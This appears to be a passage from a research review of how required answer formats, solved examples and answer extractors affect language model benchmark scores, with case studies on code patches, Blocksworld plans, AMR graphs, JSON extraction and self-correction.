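Every formatted prompt in *The Format Tax* included a written grammar, two solved examples, or both. Averaged over its full results without decoder enforcement, the six open models lost 4.1 points with the grammar alone, 3.9 with the examples alone and 4.7 with both. The examples therefore worked about as well as a description, and neither prevented the loss in accuracy. No prompt had exactly one example, and none asked for a format without a grammar or examples, so the results can't show how much an example improves on the request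 alone.

Writing quality also fell when five models had to use LaTeX, with the grammar and examples in the prompt. Another model rated their work 5 to 16 points lower. Removing the LaTeX commands before judging made little difference on average, so the judge wasn't just penalizing the markup.

A required format may lower accuracy by changing how much working a model does. About 71% of the formatted outputs were shorter than the free answers to the same questions, and right answers turned wrong most often where the lengths differed most. This correlation doesn't show that the change in length caused the errors. The models also sampled their outputs at random, so some answers would have changed on a second free run.

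Newer closed models mostly avoided the loss in accuracy. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano scored 1 to 3 points higher on average when the prompt asked for a format, while the older GPT-5-nano scored 5 points lower. Structured output therefore doesn't inherently lower accuracy.

### How much the format asks for

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that how much accuracy a model loses to a required format depends on its spare capacity. Fan tested four closed models on 100 hard competition problems with four prompts: a short request to think step by step, a long JSON template, a long XML template, and detailed prose that asked for the same content as the templates without the syntax. None of the prompts included a solved example.

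| Model | Step by step | Detailed prose | JSON | XML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% | 89.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% | 58.7% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | not reported | 44.0% | 43.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% | 34.3% |

JSON and XML lowered accuracy by similar amounts, so the quirks of one notation can't explain the drop. But the templates were very demanding. The JSON template was 1,774 characters long and required a restatement of the problem, a difficulty estimate, likely pitfalls, a check on every step and an alternative method. With a short JSON template containing only reasoning and answer fields, Haiku scored 90.3% and GPT-4o-mini 58.3%, about the same as in free text.

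Most of Haiku's loss came from a 2,048-token limit, which cut off 49% of its JSON outputs. With a limit of 8,192, its score rose to 84.0%. Fan reports no parse failures and treats the losses as reasoning errors, but the extractor took the last number in any output it couldn't parse. A truncated output would nearly always contain some number, so it would count as a wrong answer instead of a parse failure. GPT-4o-mini is better evidence for Fan's argument, because none of its outputs hit the limit and raising the limit barely helped.

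GPT-4o-mini did worst when Fan forced it to answer through a function call, a message that passes named values to a program. It scored 10%, compared with 60% in free text, and sent the values without any working before them. When the call was optional, the model made one on only 8 of the 100 problems and scored 57%.

Fan also tested delayed structure, in which the model solves the problem in prose and then writes the JSON in the same reply. Haiku's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 82.0%, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 37.4% to 56.7%. But the delayed prompt also had a much shorter template. Haiku scored 86.0% with a template of similar size and no delay, so the shorter template could account for its whole gain. GPT-4o-mini scored only 47.1% in that condition, so the delay probably did help it.

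Fan disputes the idea that the strongest closed models lose no accuracy when a format is required. On 133 competition problems, Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% when it had to answer in JSON. It missed ten problems it had solved without JSON and solved three it had missed, a difference that could be due to chance.

### What this means for a one-shot score

An example can make nearly all of a model's records readable without recovering the accuracy lost to the format. Suppose a model gets 80% of the event sentences right in prose. After one example, 98% of its records are readable and 70% of those are correct, for a score of 68.6%. Even if the content of the unreadable 2% were all correct, accuracy in that format would be 70.6%, still well below 80%.

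How much a required format lowers accuracy depends on the model and the format. A strong recent model that reasons freely before filling in a short template probably loses little. *The Format Tax* reports that, compared with free text in the same mode, requiring a format lowered Qwen3-8B's score on logic puzzles by about 11 points with thinking mode off and raised it by 1 point with thinking mode on. The risk is greater with a small model, a long template, or a syntax or example that leads the model to answer before it reasons.

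### Solving first and formatting second

An evaluator can separate solving from formatting by splitting the task into two steps. The model first answers in free text, from a prompt that doesn't mention the required syntax. It then receives a second prompt containing its own answer and one solved example of the format, and rewrites the answer as a record. The evaluator also runs the ordinary one-shot prompt on the same items and compares the free-text, rewritten and one-shot answers for each item.

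| Free answer | Rewritten answer | Ordinary one-shot answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | wrong | the format interfered with solving |
| right | wrong | wrong | the model can't put this answer in the format |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | the model couldn't solve the item |

In *The Format Tax*, answering first and reformatting in a second turn did significantly better than the single-turn method in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and worse in 2. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method that uses a single output. The model reasons freely until it writes a trigger token, and only then does the decoder start to enforce the syntax.

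The second step can change the answer as well as its format. On the science questions, Qwen3-8B's rewritten answers scored about 7 points higher than its free ones. Copying can't correct a wrong answer, so either the extractor had missed some of the free answers or the model changed some answers while rewriting them. Leaving the original question out of the second prompt makes it harder for the model to solve the problem again, and comparing the facts in the two versions shows whether it did. A second free run gives a baseline for how many answers change by chance.

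The free answer also needs a scorer that judges substance, and it may lack details that the format requires. "Carla phoned Dev on 9 June" contains everything the event record needs except the annotators' conventions, such as the order of the participants. The second prompt has to state those conventions, or the model will fail because it was never told them. For a code patch or a formal plan, a prose answer may leave much of the problem unsolved, so the model has to do part of the solving in the second step.

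## Case reports from patches, plans and meaning graphs

Most of the experiments so far used answer formats that can be described in a sentence or two, such as a label, a number in a box or a short JSON object. Code patches, plans and meaning graphs have stricter rules. The evidence about them comes mainly from benchmark papers designed to measure ability, so the effect of the example often has to be inferred from their figures.

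### Code patches

A patch is a short file that lists changes to a program. This one corrects a function that gives February 28 days in every year:

```
--- a/dates.py
+++ b/dates.py
@@ -12,4 +12,5 @@
 def days_in_month(month, year):
     if month == 2:
-        return 28
+        leap = calendar.isleap(year)
+        return 29 if leap else 28
     return LENGTHS[month]
```

The top two lines name the file before and after the change. A minus sign marks a line to remove and a plus sign a line to add. The remaining lines of code are unchanged context that helps a program find where to make the change. The line with the at signs shows that the excerpt starts at line 12 and covers four lines of the old file and five of the new one.

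Programmers read patches easily but rarely write them by hand, because the format is fiddly. The context and removed lines must match the file exactly, including the indentation, and every context line starts with an extra space that is easy to miss. The line counts come before the lines they count, so a model has to get the length of its edit right before writing it. An example shows all these conventions, but the model still has to work out the line counts for the next patch.

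*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 popular Python projects. The model receives an issue and some of the project's files, and must write a patch. A program applies the patch and runs the project's tests, and the model gets credit only if the relevant tests pass.

The prompt briefly describes what a patch contains and then shows one. This sample is the same for every issue and edits an invented file, `file.py`, which holds two textbook algorithms. It doesn't come from the benchmark's training split of 19,000 issues. It also has no issue attached, so it can show what a patch looks like but not how to get from a bug report to a fix.

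Any benefit from this sample would therefore come almost entirely from showing the format. Jimenez and colleagues give no results without the sample. They say only that adding or removing a few lines of instructions or examples didn't seem to change performance much.

Even with the sample in the prompt, many patches failed to apply. The evaluation program tried to repair them by removing extra context lines and recalculating the numbers in the header. The table covers prompts that contained exactly the files the human fix had changed.

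| Model | Patches written | Applied as written | Applied after repair as well | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 2,138 | 51% | 67% | 110 |
| GPT-4 (a quarter of the issues) | 462 | 16% | 42% | 10 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 1,262 | 22% | 40% | 12 |
| SWE-Llama 13B | 2,125 | 54% | 72% | 91 |

GPT-4 gained most from the repair, which means many of its patches had failed to apply only because of wrong numbers or surplus context. But few of those patches can have contained a correct fix, because GPT-4 solved only 10 issues in all. The researchers fine-tuned SWE-Llama, an open model, on about 10,000 issues and their patches. Before that, it typically wrote placeholders or unrelated code. Afterwards, more than a quarter of its patches still failed to apply.

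The published rates of successful application are lower than these because they count every issue, including those for which a model wrote no patch. For example, ChatGPT-3.5's published rate is 21.8%, but its context window was too short for about 42% of the issues, a limit unrelated to patch syntax.

Format was not the main obstacle in 2023. Only 7.6% of the Claude 2 patches that applied solved the issue. If all its patches had applied and solved issues at the same rate, it would have solved about 163 issues instead of 110. That estimate is probably too high, because the patches that failed to apply tended to be for harder issues. The human fix averaged 44 lines for issues where Claude 2's patch applied and 62 lines across all the issues it attempted.

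### Easier ways to submit an edit

Jimenez and colleagues also tried having the model rewrite the whole file instead of producing a patch. This format is easier to describe because it requires no line numbers or special signs, but Claude 2's score fell from 4.8% to 2.2%. On the half of the issues with shorter inputs, it fell from 7.8% to 3.9%, so the longest files can't fully explain the drop. The model may have introduced errors while copying code it didn't need to change, or it may have left some out. The researchers don't report how many of the rewritten files were usable.

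Mündler, Müller and colleagues (2024) found a better compromise in *SWT-Bench*, which uses the same projects but asks the model to reproduce the bug with a test, not to fix it. In their format, the model names the file, specifies whether to insert, replace or delete, gives an approximate location and writes out a complete function, so it doesn't have to count lines or mark each one with a sign.

On 276 issues, GPT-4's share of well-formed patches rose from 48.6% to 89.5%, and the share of issues it reproduced rose from 3.6% to 9.4%. By the formula for *r* and *a*, 3.7 points of the increase in reproduced issues come from format and 2.1 from content. Some of the content gain may also come from the format, if writing out a whole function makes it easier to get right.

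Mündler and colleagues call both set-ups zero-shot, but they say the first corresponds to the SWE-bench baseline, whose prompt contains the sample patch. If their prompt also contained that patch, changing the format helped GPT-4 far more than showing it an example of the old format did.

### When almost no patch applies

Some small models still struggle with the standard format. In *Harness Engineering as Categorical Architecture*, Banu (2026) asked an 8-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 to solve ten SWE-bench issues in three set-ups, one with a single prompt and two with a three-stage process. Banu writes that 28 of the 30 submissions failed when a program tried to apply them, but the detailed breakdown differs slightly, with 20 errors and eight empty patches. Some patches had the wrong file paths, and Banu calls the run inconclusive because it did not separate such mistakes from faulty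 syntax.

For a second run, Banu put files from each project in the prompt and added a program that checked the patches before submission. It rejected 27 of the 30 outputs, mostly because the headers contained placeholders instead of line numbers, or gave line counts that didn't match the lines below. Two calls to the model timed out. The remaining patch applied but failed its tests.

An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 did no better. The checker rejected all 30 of its outputs, even though the model got a second attempt with an explanation of what was wrong. Of the 30 outputs, 26 contained nothing that looked like a patch.

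Banu concludes that models of this size lack the "format discipline" the benchmark requires. That seems fair for these two models, which both ran in a compressed form, but the experiment can't show how well they understood the bugs, because a correct fix written as an ordinary function would have scored zero. The checker also rejected patches for wrong line counts, which the original SWE-bench evaluation would have tried to correct. Banu doesn't report including a sample patch in the prompt. One might have prevented the placeholders, much as the "1+1" example stopped Qwen3-8B from copying `\boxed{ANSWER}`, but it probably wouldn't have fixed the line counts.

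Current coding agents largely avoid the problem. An agent is a model that works in many steps and uses tools to search, read and edit files. When it finishes, ordinary software compares the edited files with the originals and writes the patch. Some agents also check each edit. *SWE-Bench-CL* (Joshi, Chowdhury and Uysal, 2025), for instance, proposes an agent whose editing tool checks the code for errors before making the change.

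Two GPT-4 agents in SWT-Bench show how much this can matter. SWE-agent edited files with tools, while AutoCodeRover used tools only to gather information and then wrote its patch in a single step.

| Agent | Well-formed patches | Issues reproduced | Success among well-formed patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 87.3% | 15.9% | 18.2% |
| AutoCodeRover | 47.1% | 9.1% | 19.3% |

SWE-agent's much higher overall score for writing tests may come entirely from submitting more usable patches. Among usable patches, the two methods did about equally well. This comparison has the usual weakness that the unusable patches may have been for harder issues.

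Models can also get the syntax of editing tools wrong. With the same tools as GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku produced a well-formed patch for 20.3% of issues and Mixtral 8x22B for only 3.3%. Mündler and colleagues saw even their best agent get stuck in loops after failed edit commands. But an agent receives the error and can try again, whereas a model that writes a single patch gets no feedback.

### Plans

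Blocksworld is a classic puzzle in which a robot hand rearranges coloured blocks on a table. Suppose a green block is on top of a white one, and the goal is to have the white block on the green one. A correct plan is:

```
unstack the green block from on top of the white block
put down the green block
pick up the white block
stack the white block on top of the green block
[PLAN END]
```

The plan must have one action per line and name every block involved. It must use "unstack" for lifting a block off another block and "pick up" for lifting one off the table. The last line is a tag that lets the extractor ignore any commentary after the plan. A person might instead write "take the green block off and put the white one on it", which is just as clear but impossible for a simple program to check.

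Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, describe the permitted actions and their rules in words, then show one solved problem. Only the solved problem shows the end tag and the layout. Their extractor turns each line into a formal command, and a plan it can't extract counts as wrong. The scoring is otherwise generous, because a checker carries out the plan and accepts any that reaches the goal. In the printed example, GPT-4 passed with a six-step plan where four steps would have been enough.

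In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) tested language models on these problems with and without the example. They also wrote the problems in PDDL, a formal planning language. The Logistics problems involve moving packages by truck and plane. Two further versions of Blocksworld keep the rules but replace the names of the actions and objects with misleading words or random strings. The table shows how many problems GPT-4 solved.

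| Problem | English, no example | English, one example | PDDL, no example | PDDL, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (600 problems) | 210 | 206 | 106 | 75 |
| Logistics (200) | 15 | 28 | 11 | 28 |
| Blocksworld, misleading names (600) | 1 | 26 | 3 | 17 |
| Blocksworld, random names (600) | 0 | 12 | not tested | not tested |

GPT-4 is an old model, so these scores are no guide to how well current models plan, but the comparison is still useful because the example's effect varied so much between tasks. The example made no real difference in ordinary English Blocksworld, where GPT-4 could evidently work out an acceptable layout without it. It roughly doubled the score in Logistics and raised scores on the renamed versions from almost nothing to a few per cent. In PDDL Blocksworld it lowered the score by about five points, a drop that chance would not easily explain.

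These figures don't include a readable rate, so a missing end tag looks the same as a plan that drops a block.

### Does a solved plan teach syntax or strategy?

A solved plan shows both how to write an action and a sequence of actions that works, and either could explain the gain with misleading names. The version with ordinary names has the same layout and gained nothing from the example, which suggests that layout alone wasn't the obstacle. But misleading names may also make a model less sure how to phrase an action.

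One variant of the example put more emphasis on method, giving the position of the blocks before and after each action and why the action was allowed. The prompt also explained what makes a plan correct. With misleading names, GPT-4 solved 54 problems instead of 26. In ordinary Blocksworld it solved 214 instead of 206, which is no real change. This is fairly good evidence that an example can convey a way of working, at least when familiar words don't already suggest one.

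Valmeekam and colleagues also retested an earlier model, Instruct-GPT3, on problems it had solved, using a different example plan. Accuracy fell, and they concluded that the model relied mainly on matching patterns. The drop is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model had already solved every problem and its score could only fall, as in Chen and colleagues' test of extra examples. A fairer test would run all 600 problems with each example and count the changes in both directions.

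GPT-3 solved six of the 600 Blocksworld problems with one example, and 122 after fine-tuning on a set of 1,000 solved problems. Hundreds of plans should be more than enough to learn the output format, yet the fine-tuned model still failed on about four problems out of five, so most of what it lacked was the ability to plan.

In *Exploring and Benchmarking Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Bohnet, Nova and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) inspected model outputs and found that one-shot prompts need careful crafting, while prompts with several examples are more robust. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, did better when they replaced "My plan is as follows" with "Your plan as plain text without formatting". They don't say how much better, but the new wording suggests that the model had been adding formatting such as bold type despite seeing a plain example.

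Their own prompts didn't explain the actions, so a model had to get the action names from the example or from memory. GPT-4 Turbo scored close to zero on their Blocksworld problems with one example and 43% with 200. With the English prompt from PlanBench, which has one example and a full list of rules, it solved 23% to 49% of problems, depending on the number of blocks. The two sets of problems aren't identical, but the near-zero score probably reflects the prompt more than GPT-4 Turbo's planning.

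The effect of a second example is harder to put down to syntax. These are Gemini 1.5 Pro's scores on the DeepMind problems:

| Prompt | 3 blocks | 4 blocks | 5 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, one example | 66.0% | 38.5% | 32.4% |
| English, two examples | 66.0% | 58.5% | 53.9% |
| PDDL, one example | 100% | 44.6% | 32.0% |
| PDDL, two examples | 100% | 44.6% | 50.9% |

With one PDDL example, the model solved every three-block problem, so it must have written all those plans in a readable form. Five-block problems use the same four actions and the same layout. If one example was enough to teach the syntax, the 19-point gain from the second example must come mostly from better plans. This reading is likely but not certain, because longer plans offer more chances for layout errors and the paper doesn't give the number of problems in each cell.

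The choice of example mattered in Logistics too. On problems with one or two packages, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 35.3% after an example of the same size and 57.6% after one with three to five packages. A larger example is more likely to include both trucks and planes, so it may show actions that the smaller one leaves out. The Ana and Ben record has the same gap, since it never shows how to fill in a place. However, Bohnet and colleagues found that models prompted with Logistics examples failed by breaking a rule or not reaching the goal, rather than by inventing actions, which again points to planning as the problem. The larger example could still have helped by making it clearer that planes were available.

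### Graphs of a sentence's meaning

Abstract Meaning Representation, or AMR, is a system in which linguists write the meaning of a sentence as a graph. For "The girl wants to sing", the graph is:

```
(w / want-01
   :ARG0 (g / girl)
   :ARG1 (s / sing-01
      :ARG0 g))
```

Each slash separates a label from a concept, and the number after a verb shows which of its dictionary senses is meant. `ARG0` is usually whoever does something, and here `ARG1` is what the girl wants. The last line reuses the label `g` because the girl is the one who would sing, although the sentence mentions her only once.

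AMR's brackets are easy to copy, but its conventions are harder because AMR is designed to represent meaning regardless of wording. "The girl adjusted the machine" and "The girl made adjustments to the machine" have the same graph. The graph for "served as president" uses a special concept for holding a role in an organisation and has no node for "serve". If two clauses contrast, the contrast goes at the top of the graph, above both verbs. A handful of examples will show some of these conventions but miss many others.

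Ettinger, Hwang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are An Expert Linguistic Annotator*, tested three models on 30 sentences. One prompt only named AMR and asked for a graph. The other added five sentences with their correct graphs, chosen from outside the test set for their similarity to the test sentence. The researchers judged the models' graphs by hand and allowed small deviations from the official notation.

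| Model | Examples | Basic form | Main event | Top node | Acceptable overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | none | 70% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| GPT-3 | five | 100% | 70% | 50% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | none | 70% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | five | 100% | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | none | 100% | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | five | 100% | 70% | 60% | 10% |

Most of the models' graphs had the right form without any example, so the models had evidently seen AMR in training. With five examples, 100% of every model's graphs had the right form, but almost none were fully acceptable. Better formatting left most of the ability gap in all three cases, most clearly in this one.

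But examples also raised GPT-4's score on the main event from 40% to 70%. Its basic form was already perfect without them, so better basic formatting can't explain the gain. The examples may have shown the model what AMR treats as the main event, or the model may have copied structure from them, since they were chosen to resemble the sentence it was analysing.

At a finer level, the researchers checked whether the graphs included everything that belonged to an event. They checked only the graphs that the model produced after seeing five examples, because those produced without examples got the basics wrong too often. They also ran a version in which the model saw no examples and answered in plain English instead of producing a graph.

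| Judged correct | GPT-3, graph | ChatGPT, graph | GPT-4, graph | GPT-3, English | ChatGPT, English | GPT-4, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in the event | 40% | 40% | 50% | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Details of the event | 40% | 50% | 50% | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| Details of the participants | 10% | 20% | 40% | 20% | 20% | 40% |

The English answers were about as good as the graphs and often contained similar mistakes. If the notation had been the obstacle, they should have been much better. For "He woke to an angry house and darkness in the windows", GPT-4 found two events instead of one in both versions. The comparison is imperfect because only the graph prompt had examples, and an English answer can still break a linguistic convention. But it is much stronger evidence about ability than a graph score alone.

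A program that compares graphs couldn't read many of GPT-4's, even though the human judges had accepted the basic form of all of them. On ten sentences from 2023 websites, repairing the notation so that every graph was readable raised GPT-4's similarity to the correct graphs from 0.26 to 0.47, where 1 is a perfect match. AMRBART, a program trained specifically for this task, scored 0.79, so notation accounted for about 40% of the original gap. The true gap may be somewhat smaller, because the researchers made the correct graphs for these sentences by editing the output of another trained parser, which could favour AMRBART.

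*Can LLMs Interpret and Leverage Structured Linguistic Representations?* (Raut, Zhu and Pacheco, 2025) tested the opposite skill by giving three small open models finished graphs and asking them to reconstruct the sentences. Given five examples from the training split, Llama 3.1 8B produced sentences with an average similarity of 81% to the originals. Phi-3 was the best of the three without examples, at 74%, but the worst with them.

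The reading test doesn't overturn the 2023 result. A reader of the graph above can guess the sentence from "girl", "want" and "sing" without knowing when AMR puts a contrast at the top. The similarity measure also rewards a roughly correct meaning, whereas a graph is acceptable only if every part is correct. The 2023 figures for writing graphs are too old to show what current models can do, and the reading test doesn't provide newer ones.

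### Valid JSON with the wrong values

Recent models show a similar gap with JSON, a much more familiar format. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models a source text, a question and a schema, with no solved example. The models had to return JSON that fitted the schema and held the right values. Most produced valid output well over 90% of the time, but the highest value accuracy was 83.0% on ordinary text, 67.2% on text from scanned documents and 23.7% on meeting transcripts, which are much longer. The researchers work for JigsawStack, whose own model is among those tested.

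Invalid JSON counts as having no correct values, so even small differences in validity affect the ranking. Across all sources, GPT-5.4 produced valid output 99.3% of the time, with a value accuracy of 79.8%. The figures for Gemma 4 31B were 94.3% and 77.8%. Dividing each model's accuracy by its share of valid outputs puts Gemma slightly ahead, at about 82.5% to 80.4%, although this assumes that its invalid outputs weren't on harder questions.

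Some of the remaining errors come from strict scoring rather than a failure to understand the text. A value must match exactly, so "United States" scores zero where the answer is "American", and correct items in a different order also score zero. One printed record requires six values: the names and nationalities of two directors, whether the nationalities match, and a sentence of reasoning. By the stated formula, a model that got every fact right but worded its reasoning differently would score five out of six, or 83%.

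A schema specifies that a nationality must be text, but not whether to write a country or an adjective. One example would show which to use, so it might raise value accuracy even for a model whose JSON is already perfect, though the benchmark didn't test this.

Examples can also clarify a step in the reasoning. In one team-allocation task, a model reads a story about three people and two jobs, works out how skilled each person is and how well they work together, and chooses the best assignment. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague et al., 2024) singles out this task as an exception because the last step, combining these judgments into one choice, was clearer in the examples than in the written instructions. A model could judge every person correctly and use the right format, but still choose the wrong assignment because it didn't know how to weigh skill against teamwork.

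## Published results that changed when answers were re-read or an example was added

An evaluator who suspects that formatting distorted a result can rescore the stored outputs with a second extractor, or repeat the test with one solved example in the prompt.

An extractor that ignored bars at the ends of a line would find the correct record in `| phone | Carla, Dev | 9 June | |`. The score would rise, but not because of a better answer, since the output is the same. No extractor can recover text the model never wrote, such as the end of a record cut off when the model ran out of tokens. Showing the Ana and Ben example might get the model to finish the record, but that takes a new run, in which the answers may change too.

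### Training that moved answers into a box

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and code. Developers often report that such a model also improves on tests in other subjects, and they take this as a sign that what it learned carries over.

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, checked how much of this improvement comes from the extractor. Lyu generated new outputs from seven pairs of models, each a released model and the base model it was trained from. Lyu then scored the same outputs twice, first with extractors copied from public code and then with one fixed extractor that accepts a clearly stated answer either in `\boxed{}` or in the text.

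On 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, training appeared to raise a model's score by 30.6 points when the extractor accepted only boxed answers. With a corrected extractor, the gain on the same outputs was 9.8 points. For example, on a question about a runner's average speed, the base model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while the trained model put the letter B in a box. Both were right, but the original extractor counted only the trained model's answer as correct.

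Four pairs, all with 7 billion parameters, showed a clear gain that could also be measured with the fixed extractor. On three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, these pairs gained an average of 22.5 points when scored with the public extractors and 4.0 points when scored with the fixed one. About 82% of the 22.5-point gain was therefore format gain. The intervention had mostly changed how the models presented their answers, as the router had in the six-prompt mathematics sweep.

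Asking for a single letter inside the box didn't solve the problem. The format share was 79% with that request and 86% with no format request, because the trained models still used the box more often than the base models. Lyu never showed the models a solved question with a boxed letter, so we don't know whether one example would have made the base models use the box as often as the trained ones.

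Lyu wrote the fixed extractor, which could itself have produced the result. As a check, two language models read 2,720 of the responses without being told which model had written each one, and a third settled their disagreements. No person read the responses. The format share by this check was 77%. In about a tenth of the responses, the language models found an answer the fixed extractor had missed, and those answers were more often correct when they came from the trained models.

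The 82% depends heavily on which public extractors Lyu chose. Nearly all of it comes from extractors that check the box first, which their makers don't use on these three tests. On the outputs where the box-only extractors showed a gain of 30.6 points, the Qwen2.5-Math project's extractor, which also accepts letters in the text, showed a gain of 1.0. Lyu also pooled only the comparisons with a clearly positive reported gain, which tends to select those an extractor has inflated. Including every comparison with a non-zero gain lowers the share to 75%.

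For these reasons, Lyu doesn't offer the 82% as an estimate for any published score, but the same thing could have happened in published work. Lyu surveyed 18 recent releases and found 17 results on multiple-choice tests outside the training subject. At least 13 of them were scored by reading answers out of generated text.

The result was very different for a larger pair, Qwen2.5-32B and a model trained from it with another recipe. The format share was 2.1%, with a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points. When prompted to box its answers, this base model already did so nearly every time, so training had little formatting to fix. One pair isn't enough to tell whether size, the training recipe or the base model caused the difference.

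### Second attempts that repaired the first

A model's score can also rise when it reviews its own work. In self-correction experiments, researchers prompt a model to check an answer it has given, and the model may then revise it. Researchers usually treat the change in accuracy as a change in reasoning.

In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) followed each question from the first answer to the last, much as Long and colleagues had compared each item's output with and without examples. They counted a change as one of content only if both answers were readable. They counted a format recovery if the first answer was unreadable and the last was readable and correct, and a format loss if the first was correct and the last was unreadable.

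The largest gain in their main tests was 14.5 points, for Qwen3.5-9B on MMLU. Of those points, 13.8 came from format recoveries and 0.7 from changes in content. Gemma 4 12B gained between 0.5 and 4.0 points on three tests, though none of its readable answers changed. In a smaller test of Tencent's much larger Hy3, reviewing raised the MMLU score by 27.5 points, again without changing any readable answers.

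Some of this may not be format repair. Many first answers were unreadable because the model had run out of tokens. In some of those cases, the model may not have solved the problem yet, and a second turn would have let it finish. To test this, Chen and colleagues kept the working from both turns and forced the model to follow it with an option letter, or with digits for arithmetic. This made every answer readable without letting the model do any more working.

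Among cases where at least 8% of first answers had been unreadable, the forced answers closed a median of 71% of the gap between the total gain and the content part. They should have closed all of it if reviewing had only repaired the format. (The paper reports eight such cases, but only six in its results meet the threshold, and 71% is the median of those six.) Qwen3.5-9B's gain on MMLU fell from 14.5 points to 5.3. The rest could be real correction or an effect of asking for the answer again.

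There were exceptions. Reviewing gave Qwen3.5-4B a real gain of about 3 points on TriviaQA, a test with short written answers. The two smallest models often changed readable answers, usually for the worse.

Chen and colleagues first used the placeholder `#### <answer>` to show where the answer should go, but some models copied it, much as Qwen3-8B had copied `\boxed{ANSWER}`. They replaced the placeholder with worked examples, shortened the review instruction and raised the token limit. For Qwen3.5-4B on GSM8K, the effect of reviewing then went from a loss of 6.8 points to a gain of 1.0. Format accounted for nearly all of the original loss. Because they made all three changes at once, we can't tell how much the examples contributed.

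They also say the content part stayed small when the prompts changed, but for Qwen3.5-0.8B on ARC-Challenge it went from +4.4 points to −4.7. They later fixed a fault in the extractor used for the earlier multiple-choice runs, and that fault may have caused the change.

Showing a model the answer marker doesn't always make its answers readable. Chen and colleagues reran another team's published self-correction prompt, which asks for the final answer between double hash marks and gives "## 1 ##" as an example. With this prompt, 13% of Qwen3.5-4B's first answers were unreadable. The marker was a poor choice for Qwen models because they often use the same marks for headings.

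### A deficit that reversed under another answer format

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA to reason in Greek. All 12 fine-tuned versions they checked did worse than the originals on commonsense questions, with a deficit of 3.0 points, which seemed to suggest that the training had made the models forget something. When the researchers asked the same 300 questions again and requested only a letter, the fine-tuned models scored 1.7 points higher than the originals.

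They conclude that the models had never lost the ability. The reversal shows that the first result depended on how they asked, but besides changing the format, the letter-only prompt also stopped the models from reasoning at length. If reasoning in Greek sometimes led a model from a right answer to a wrong one, the letter-only prompt would hide the problem, and someone who used the model for reasoning would still run into it. Having a second reader check the original long outputs would better test whether the extractor was at fault.

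A letter-only prompt isn't suitable for every test, because switching formats to remove one distortion can easily introduce another. On logic questions with three possible answers, the letter-only prompt lowered the original model's score to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing.

Both commonsense figures are also small compared with the variation between training runs. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained the same configuration three times with different random seeds, the average score varied by 7.7 points, mostly because of the logic test. The agreement among 12 versions is stronger evidence than a single 3-point loss, although those versions shared much of their training data.

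In the same study, better formatting did not raise the score on one test. The first Greek version of OpenAI's model left out the requested answer line on 83.5% of the commonsense questions. After the researchers added training data that demonstrated the answer format, this fell to 25.7%, but accuracy barely changed, going from 53.7% to 53.3%. Their scorer searched the rest of the text when the line was missing, so it was presumably already finding most of the answers. If it had read only the requested line, the same change would have looked like a large improvement in commonsense reasoning.

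Their scorer marked five of 1,100 mathematics answers wrong because it misread Greek numbers. In Greek, 17,500 is written as 17.500, which the scorer read as 17.5. Re-reading the outputs can fix such errors, but an example that used the Greek convention would make them more likely.

### One example for a pruned model

*The Benchmark Illusion* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of a published comparison that changed after one example was added. The paper studies pruning, which removes some of a model's weights so that it takes less computing power to run. The main model was Qwen3-8B with half of its weights removed, and the task was to answer questions about short passages in several languages.

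The pruned model did much worse than the full model in some languages when the prompt had no example. Wen and colleagues then repeated the test with one solved question in the prompt. The table shows the full model's lead in points.

| Language | No example | One example |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 23.5 | 5.5 |
| Russian | 14.0 | 3.5 |
| Arabic | 12.5 | 1.0 |
| Bengali | 10.0 | 7.5 |
| Telugu | 5.5 | 1.0 |

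Each language had 200 questions, so the lead fell from 47 questions to 11 in Swahili and from 25 to 2 in Arabic. These figures alone don't show how much the pruned model gained, because the lead would also shrink if the stronger model got worse.

For each language, the researchers used the first item in the dataset that wasn't among the 200 test questions as the example for every question, rather than searching for a helpful one. The example consisted of a passage cut to 300 characters, a question and a short answer. They cut the test passages to 500 characters in both runs, so the only difference between the runs was the example.

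Wen and colleagues argue that after pruning, the model mostly still gave the right answer a fairly high probability but ranked something else first. They acknowledge that the example may also have helped "by clarifying the expected format or answer style".

This is a serious alternative, as the paper's own illustration shows. Asked when the Azores were discovered, the full model correctly wrote "Around 1427". The pruned model wrote "the 15th century", which is less precise but includes 1427. The scorer counted it as an error because it didn't contain the reference answer. An example that answered a similar question with a year might have fixed this.

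The prompt's wording could cause a similar problem. The passages and questions were in the language being tested, but the instruction "Answer in a few words" was always in English. If pruning made the model more likely to reply in English, a correct reply to a Swahili question could fail to match the reference answer. The example would show the model which language to use. Reading a sample of the Swahili outputs would quickly show whether it was replying in English.

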